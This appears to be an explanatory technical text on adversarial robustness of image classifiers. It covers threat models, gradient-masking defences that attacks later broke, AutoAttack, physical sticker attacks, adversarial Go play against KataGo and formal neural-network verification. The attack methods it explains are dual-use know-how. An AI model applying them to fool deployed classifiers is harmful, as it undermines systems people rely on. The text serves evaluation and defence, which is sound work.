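No single cause accounts for all adversarial examples. The idea that they are isolated points doesn't explain why they transfer between models or why later researchers found broad regions of them. Deep networks are not exactly linear, but in any model whose output depends on many inputs at once, the effects of small changes to those inputs can add up. This explains how a change too small to see can have a large effect, regardless of why the model learned its weights.

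Recent work on why models learn such weights keeps both explanations from the 2019 debate over whether adversarial examples are features or bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters. On this view, the answer differs from one example to the next and depends partly on the attack used.

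Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns specific to one dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as the features of natural images, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, which is a stronger test than high accuracy on one classification task.

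The result of the relabelling experiment holds whichever side of this dispute is right. The features helped new networks classify pictures that were not used to train those networks or to create the attacks, which chance patterns in a training sample could not do.

### Why each failure needs its own test

Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability can occur together or separately. The linear MNIST classifier was vulnerable but had not overfitted. A model can also overfit without being vulnerable. Suppose that, by coincidence, most of the cracked castings in the factory's training sample had a large chalk mark. A model that learned to identify cracks by the mark would do badly on new castings, but changing the image by a few brightness levels could not add or remove the mark.

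A test for one failure is therefore poor evidence about the other. But the adversarial test needs held-out inputs too. On the training pictures alone, the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues would have looked almost perfectly robust. Running the same attack on both training and held-out inputs also helps to find the cause of poor robustness. Suppose model B, which had a robust accuracy of 40% on the factory's new photographs, scores 90% under the same attack on its training photographs. B's robustness has then overfitted, and the developers should try stopping training earlier or collecting more photographs. If B scores about 40% on both sets, it never learned to resist the attack. More photographs of the same kind would probably change little, and the developers would have to change the training method or use a larger network.

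## How are adversarial tests built, and when can a pass be trusted?

Developers can learn from running the same attack on model B's training and held-out photographs only if the attack is good at finding harmful alterations. Missed alterations can only make the measured robust accuracy too high, so testers spend much of their effort checking the attack itself.

### Stating what the attacker may do

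An adversarial test starts from a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A supplier wants the factory to accept cracked castings and gains nothing if it rejects sound ones. The test should therefore alter photographs of cracked castings and count how many the model then labels "sound". An average over all photographs could hide a complete failure on cracked castings, as it did for the function that labels every casting "sound".

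The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set. Testers usually limit either the change to each pixel or the total length of the change, ‖r‖. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, a common limit on the total length is 0.5. Under this limit, an attacker could change every value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels, or change a single value by half the full range. Training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others, so a score under one limit is weak evidence of robustness under another.

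Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers added to the model's output does not qualify, because an attacker can find the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

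Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, but succeeds equally often on both, the model that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

With these choices made, the supplier of the crack detector can make a claim that others could refute, such as that the model still detects at least 85% of cracked castings when an attacker who knows all its parameters can change every pixel by up to 8 levels.

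### Searching for the worst case

The tester runs the model on held-out photographs, counts its errors as failures, and attacks the photographs it got right. Random alterations can't replace an attack because they almost never produce a harmful pattern.

Projected gradient descent is the usual starting point, but an attack that works well on one model may work badly on another, so testers should use several different attacks. They should then count a photograph as a failure if any of the attacks fools the model on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 photographs, and only 10 photographs are common to both. Either attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. But an attacker can try both on every photograph and keep whichever works, which fools the model on 50 photographs, so the tester should report an accuracy of 50%.

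Even this figure is only an upper bound, because a third attack might defeat the model on more.

### How a weak search makes a weak model look strong

A gradient attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes, the gradient that the attack follows is

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) · (gradient of the wrong class's score − gradient of the right class's score)

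where p is the probability of the right class. If the right class leads by 5 points, p is 0.9933 and the first factor is 0.0067, which is small but usable. Now suppose the developers multiply all scores by 100. The highest score is still the highest, so every answer stays the same. But the lead is now 500 points, and the first factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The attack has no direction to follow and leaves the picture as it was. The tester records a perfect defence, although the harmful alterations are exactly where they were before.

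In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and projected gradient descent had almost no effect. When they divided the model's scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design deprives an attacker of a useful gradient, and describe three ways in which this happens:

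- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains a step with no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with six ones followed by four zeros, so a tiny change in brightness usually changes nothing. The attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth ramp for the steps when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence alters each picture at random, for example by resizing it, so a gradient computed for one random choice misleads the attack on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices.
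- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the picture through a long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain.

### Defences that did not hold

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model used in each paper. They could not reduce the robustness of the other two, which both used adversarial training, below the level claimed.

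Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and circumvented all thirteen.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the later attack |
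|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a second network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The last row shows how researchers develop an adaptive attack. In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer of the network passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The designers intended this to disrupt the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps instead of the original 40, and saw the loss jump erratically. They then plotted the loss close to a few pictures and found small plateaus separated by cliffs, so a gradient was valid only on its own plateau. Their final attack took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points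 around the picture, which smoothed out the cliffs. Adversarial training alone does far better than 0.16%, so the added defence made the model weaker.

Defences that detect altered pictures can fail too. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each picture and rejected it if the scores changed unusually. Its designers reported that this caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until their scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The classifier mislabelled every altered picture, and the simpler version of the detector caught 17% of them. When the researchers also accounted for the noise in their attack, the detector caught none.

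None of this needed new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an older defence without asking how it should change for their own. The thirteen defences are not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But all had passed peer review, and almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers, so passing either is not good evidence of robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle of new defences and attacks that break them. It concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large systems.

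### Signs that the search has failed

Some test results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Test result | Why it points to a faulty search |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step attack should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck |
| An attacker without access to the parameters does better than one with access | The informed attacker could use the same method |
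| Some pictures survive when the attacker may change them without limit | An unlimited attacker can replace the picture with one of another class |
| Random search finds failures that the gradient attack missed | The gradient should lead to them far more quickly |
| Much larger permitted changes do not produce more failures | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |

The original thermometer encoding paper had reported one of these signs. Its model was 80% accurate under direct attack but 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different model.

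Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not produce more failures, and that the attack succeeds on an undefended copy of the model and on one that the testers have broken on purpose. They warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item on their checklist. Passing the checklist therefore rules out known mistakes, but the testers still have to ask what would defeat this particular model.

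Who runs the test also matters. Designers want their defence to work and may stop looking for attacks too soon, whereas an outside team needs to find only one that succeeds. Outsiders can start sooner if the developers release the code and the trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than testing them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Outside teams are scarce, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with steps twice as large as the permitted change. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stopped, they halve the step size and resume from the best point found so far.

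One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a variant of this ratio, which it applies to nine wrong classes in turn:

−(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 8, 5 and 2, with the right class first, the ratio is −3/6, or −0.5. If the developers multiply the scores by 100, the ratio is −300/600, still −0.5, so rescaling no longer disables the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture. Each attack runs only on pictures that survived the earlier ones, so a picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

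Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two models, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. They recommend it as the minimal test for a new defence. It is still in common use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool.

The public benchmark RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results. Its staff run the test themselves, and if somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices when they answer, or run an optimisation procedure for each input (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Such designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust. One randomised model in the study by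 Tramèr and colleagues misclassified the same unaltered picture 5 to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submitted one picture 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

RobustBench uses these exclusions to address an objection from Tramèr and colleagues, who say that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A fixed test may be adequate for conventional designs but can still overestimate the robustness of unusual ones. In late 2020, a k-Winners-Take-All model had a robust accuracy of 18.5% on RobustBench, while another had 0.16% under an attack designed for that defense. Because the networks differed, the figures are not directly comparable.

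Developers can also overfit a defence to a fixed test. If they adjust the defence until AutoAttack fails, the AutoAttack score overstates the defence's resistance to other attacks, just as a score on a reused test set overstates accuracy. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, to the single use of a held-out test set.

### What the best models score

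An ordinary model on the RobustBench list classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack. In late 2020, the most robust model classified 65.87% correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for the current leader. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% on ImageNet for a network called Swin-L, one of the highest published results.

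| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.3% |
| The same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures | 93.6% | 79.7% |
| Best accuracy of any ordinary model on unaltered pictures | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet attacker may change each pixel only half as much, so the 13-point gap between the columns does not measure how much harder ImageNet is. The ImageNet figure comes from 1,000 pictures, which gives it a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it is indistinguishable from the 62.12% in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

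Amini and colleagues also produced the leading CIFAR-10 model by modifying models that already had adversarial training. Their method suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, which carry little useful information but help an attacker. It raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, so the order at the top depends on the version of the leaderboard. The same paper tested models on a quarter of the images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores were about half a point higher than the official ones, a difference at least as large as some of the gains between competing methods.

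The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered pictures is partly due to differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Few papers on robust models report this comparison.

The factory's contract requires 85% robust accuracy for changes of up to 8 levels. No model on Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list reaches that. Telling cracked castings from sound ones may be easier than sorting small images into ten classes, but a supplier who claims to meet the clause should expect close questioning about the attack used in the test.

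### Tests without an attacker

Fog, blur and a dirty lens also alter pictures, but nobody chooses them to cause an error. ImageNet-C, a test collection by Hendrycks and Dietterich, contains ImageNet pictures with simulated damage of this kind at several severities. Testers average the model's accuracy across all types and severities. Much of this damage is easy to see, and it can change pixel values by far more than 8 levels.

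The average estimates how often a model will be wrong when conditions get worse and nobody interferes. AutoAttack tests whether someone who wants a wrong answer can get one. A factory with honest suppliers and a dusty camera needs the average more than the AutoAttack result. A good result on one test doesn't replace the other, because dust rarely produces the worst permitted pattern, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels cannot produce fog.

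An average score can hide a failure on one type of damage, such as glare from an oil film, so testers should report results for each type separately. Small details of the procedure can also affect rankings. In May 2022, RobustBench stopped resizing and cropping ImageNet-C pictures that were already the right size, and the correction swapped the top two models.

### Tests borrowed from software engineering

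All these tests need correct labels. Software engineers call the source of correct answers a test oracle. For a learned model, the oracle is often a person who has to inspect every picture. Metamorphic testing, which TR 5469 recommends, avoids much of this work because testers only need to know how two answers should be related.

Take a photograph x and its mirror image m(x). A casting does not crack or heal when somebody flips its photograph, so the model should satisfy

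f(m(x)) = f(x)

Suppose the factory runs 1,000 unlabelled photographs and their mirror images through the model, and the two answers differ for 60 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the testers know, without labelling anything, that the error rate is at least 3% (60 of 2,000 answers). They don't know which answer in a pair is wrong, and they can't detect pairs in which both answers are wrong but the same.

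A function that calls every casting "sound" passes this test. To catch it, the testers need a relation in which the answer should change. They could draw a realistic crack on photographs of sound castings and check that the answer becomes "cracked". Choosing relations takes engineering knowledge, and a bad choice produces false alarms. For example, brightening a photograph should not change the answer unless the added light washes out the crack.

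An adversarial test also checks a relation of this kind, that small changes to the input should not change the answer. But it searches the perturbation set for the worst violation, while a metamorphic test usually applies a few alterations the testers chose.

Software engineers also measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Counting lines of code is useless for a neural network, because a single photograph makes almost every line run. DeepXplore, a testing system that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, counts neurons, the network's small computing units:

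neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

If the test photographs push 620 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, coverage is 62%. DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise coverage and make several models for the same task disagree. It uses this disagreement in place of an oracle.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage did not reliably expose more defects and tended to produce less natural inputs and a narrower range of answers. One likely reason is that errors depend on how neurons act together. If one photograph activates the first of two neurons and another activates the second, both neurons count as covered, even if the model fails only when they are active together.

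A high coverage percentage is not evidence that a model is safe, even with later, finer measures, such as those that divide each neuron's range into bands. Supporters of coverage can still argue that a very low percentage suggests a narrow set of tests, which would justify using coverage to spot gaps.

### Does any real attacker work pixel by pixel?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that tests that make tiny changes to an input seldom match what a real attacker would do. A dishonest supplier, for example, does not need to make an invisible alteration, because perhaps no one will look at the photograph. He can turn the casting, paint over the crack or put a sticker on it, but he cannot set the brightness of individual pixels, because the photograph belongs to the factory.

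Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change threat model is "highly limited" and differs from real threats. They defend it by arguing that a precise definition lets researchers measure progress, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

That second point is a reasonable expectation, but it is not guaranteed. It would be guaranteed if the set of realistic perturbations included all the tiny changes, but the changes a supplier can make with stickers do not include them all. A failed test is therefore a strong warning, and the factory should follow it up with attacks that its suppliers could carry out.

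A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it covers only the changes the test permits. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust ImageNet models agree with people more generally. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust models confidently gave different answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models used in these pairs agreed with people about half the time. This was almost inevitable, since one model in each pair had to be wrong by the human standard. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a better comparison. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. These models were robust to small changes but still drew the boundaries between categories differently from people.

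Attacks on physical objects come closer to what the supplier could do. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) designed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Because a camera captures a sign from changing distances and angles, they optimised one pattern for its average effect across many photographs and confined it to the areas the stickers would cover. The same averaging defeats randomised defences. The stickers were easy to see, but a passer-by could take them for graffiti.

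The experiment shows that an attack can still work when photographed by a camera, but not that a complete vehicle would drive past the sign, since a vehicle can also use maps, several views and other sensors. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that many people have a financial motive for attacking self-driving cars. The factory's supplier does have a motive and handles every casting before it is photographed, so a sticker test is worth running on the crack detector.

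### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, an attacker needs no hidden changes, because every legal move is a permitted input. KataGo is a learned Go program that plays better than the best humans. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network during training and learned to win consistently, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

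The adversary's best-known method is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human players can learn the method and use it without a computer.

KataGo is strong. It had played an enormous number of games against itself, and matches against strong opponents would only have confirmed its rating. Those opponents try to play well, so they seldom steer the game towards positions that are bad for a good player but worse for KataGo. Its high average performance was therefore no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who looked for those positions.

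Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the weakness. They tested three defenses: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other's latest version, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the original adversary, but new adversaries trained against each of them learned to win.

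## What can be proved about a model's robustness?

Each of the defended Go programs lost to an adversary that its developers had not seen, and any test that searches for failures can miss some. A proof can rule out failures for every input in a set, including those that no attacker has tried. Researchers have built programs called verifiers that produce such proofs for some learned models. Most of these models are small, and the property that verifiers prove is narrower than what "robust" usually means.

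### Writing the property down

As Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, explain, a property for a verifier has two parts. The precondition fixes which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition fixes what must be true of the model's output for each of them. Suppose the crack detector computes a score sₖ for each class k and answers with the highest-scoring class. Let c be its answer for a photograph x. The local robustness property is then:

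- Precondition: |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j
- Postcondition: s_c(x′) > sₖ(x′) for every other class k

The precondition describes the perturbation set. The property is local because it concerns one photograph. It requires only that the model's answer, c, stay the same across that set, so testers have to check separately that c is the correct label.

The verifier searches for a violation, meaning an input x′ that meets the precondition but not the postcondition. If it finds one, it has found an adversarial example. If it shows that none can exist, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time and return "unknown".

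Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements attacks because they can give only an upper bound. Suppose the factory examines 1,000 photographs. The model mislabels 350 of them, either as they are or under attack, and the verifier proves that it labels another 600 correctly under every permitted alteration. The remaining 50 are undecided, so robust accuracy on these photographs is between 60% and 65%.

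### Requirements for a collision-avoidance system

Engineers can sometimes prove properties derived from a system's purpose rather than from sample inputs. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

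Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then returns max(0, z).

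Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten requirements on these networks with a verifier of the same name. The table shows seven of them:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
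| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
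| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The other three requirements each concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved them all. The slowest took 50 hours.

The counterexample in the last row exposed a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the requirement had been stricter than necessary.

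They also checked local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network, with a maximum change δ to each input. Around one of the five, the network's advice could change at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.025. Larger values of δ took longer to check. Around another input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

A proof of local robustness is weaker evidence of safety than a proof of one of the requirements. A network that wrongly advises "clear of conflict" at a point and at every nearby point is locally robust there. Checking the network against the requirement about an intruder directly ahead would reveal this error. But engineers could write that requirement only because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write a precondition on pixel brightness that covers exactly the photographs of cracked castings, so testers of the crack detector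 have to start from individual photographs.

### Why the proofs can take days

A ReLU has two states. It is active when its input z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and standard methods could quickly decide whether a violation exists. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

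Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then fixing these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. Still, checking the requirement in the first row of the table took 1.5 million splits.

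Reluplex did much better than general-purpose tools on eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit. It solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the best two of four general logic solvers solved two each.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed violation, by running the network on it, but that a method guaranteed to find violations quickly in every network would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

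clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If two terms are true, the result is 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. If none is true, it is 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c and adds up the results for all the clauses. A puzzle with 20 clauses therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives an output of 20. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical networks are much easier to verify.

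### Interval bounds by hand

A verifier can save time by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output, even if the range is wider than necessary. This network is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose each input may be up to 0.1 away from the point (1, 0.5), so x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network:

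- x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. Both are positive, so h₁ has the same range.
- x₁ − x₂ is between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and so is h₂.
- y is between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The true range of y is narrower. Both ReLUs are active throughout, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculated range is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. To get y = 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first ReLU and 1.1 in the second at the same time.

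Now suppose the requirement is that y exceeds 0.7. The requirement is true, since y is never below 0.8, so no counterexample exists. But the interval calculation cannot prove this, because it cannot rule out values as low as 0.6.

A method is sound if everything it proves is true. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true range always lies inside the calculated one. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is incomplete, as the claim about 0.7 shows. Bounds are loose when the calculated range is wider than the true one; in this example, it is twice as wide. In a deep network, the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

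### Tighter bounds and case splits

Linear relaxation reduces the looseness by bounding each unit with a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of with two numbers. In the example, the formulas for h₁ and h₂ are exact and x₁ cancels out, so the verifier obtains y = 2x₂, which proves that y exceeds 0.7.

Relaxation becomes approximate when a ReLU could be either active or inactive. Suppose each input can now differ by up to 0.5 from its value at (1, 0.5), so x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. The first ReLU is still always active, but z = x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the second could be in either state. The new requirement is that y exceeds −0.1.

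To find a lower bound on y, the verifier needs an upper bound on h₂. The lowest straight line that never falls below the ReLU connects its values at the two ends of the range, 0 at z = −0.5 and 1.5 at z = 1.5:

h₂ ≤ 0.75z + 0.375

Substituting this into y gives:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.25, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. This is much better than the −1 from intervals, but it still does not prove the requirement.

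Branch-and-bound finishes the job by splitting the inputs into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is active and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is inactive and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

Both bounds exceed −0.1, so the requirement holds for every permitted input. If either case had remained unproved, the verifier would have split it on another ReLU. Once it has split on every uncertain ReLU, nothing is left to approximate, so branch-and-bound is complete for networks of this kind. However, the number of cases can double with every split. Tighter bounds help mainly by settling cases before they need splitting.

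The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs many calculations in parallel on graphics processors. The α refers to adjustable slopes. Finding an upper bound on y requires a lower bound on h₂, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example, this gives an upper bound on y of 2.5 − 0.5α, which falls from 2.5 at α = 0 to the true maximum of 2 at α = 1. In a large network, the program tunes thousands of such slopes with the same kind of gradient steps that developers use in training. The β refers to a method for using the conditions from the case splits to tighten the bounds. For instance, using the condition x₁ < x₂ in the second case above can raise the lower bound from 0.5 to 1.

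### Results from the verification competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), summarises the edition held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on 16 sets of queries in the main track and nine in an extended track. Each query consisted of a network, a property and a time limit.

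α,β-CROWN won in 2025 by solving 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. "Solved" does not mean "robust", because 1,082 of the solutions were counterexamples. In one set of 180 queries about image classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and only 22 proofs.

The overall share also depends heavily on which queries the organisers include. Two tiny sentence classifiers account for 1,080 of the 2,699, and without them the share falls to 92%. Results for individual sets vary more:

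| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predictors of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
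| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs uncertain even in a very large network. The transformers are more complicated networks, but their designers had already reduced them to two or three layers to make verification possible. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and their queries allow each pixel to change by only one brightness level. However, the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out queries that a simple method could prove, so the shares for these sets understate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary pictures.

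The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 main sets, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Its tool may suit these queries particularly well, although all the teams voted on which sets entered the main track.

Progress since Reluplex has been fast. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds each, including those on the requirement about strong turns and the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out. Better hardware explains part of the improvement. But the largest models are still far too large to verify. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the competition's typical networks have up to a few million parameters, while language models can have hundreds of billions.

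### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition's organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

In 2025, this check produced a surprise. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The number of answers that counted as wrong, or that lacked a required counterexample, changed considerably:

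| Tool | Exact violations only | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs and looks for violations near the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The other tools aim to give proofs, although NNV also includes a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

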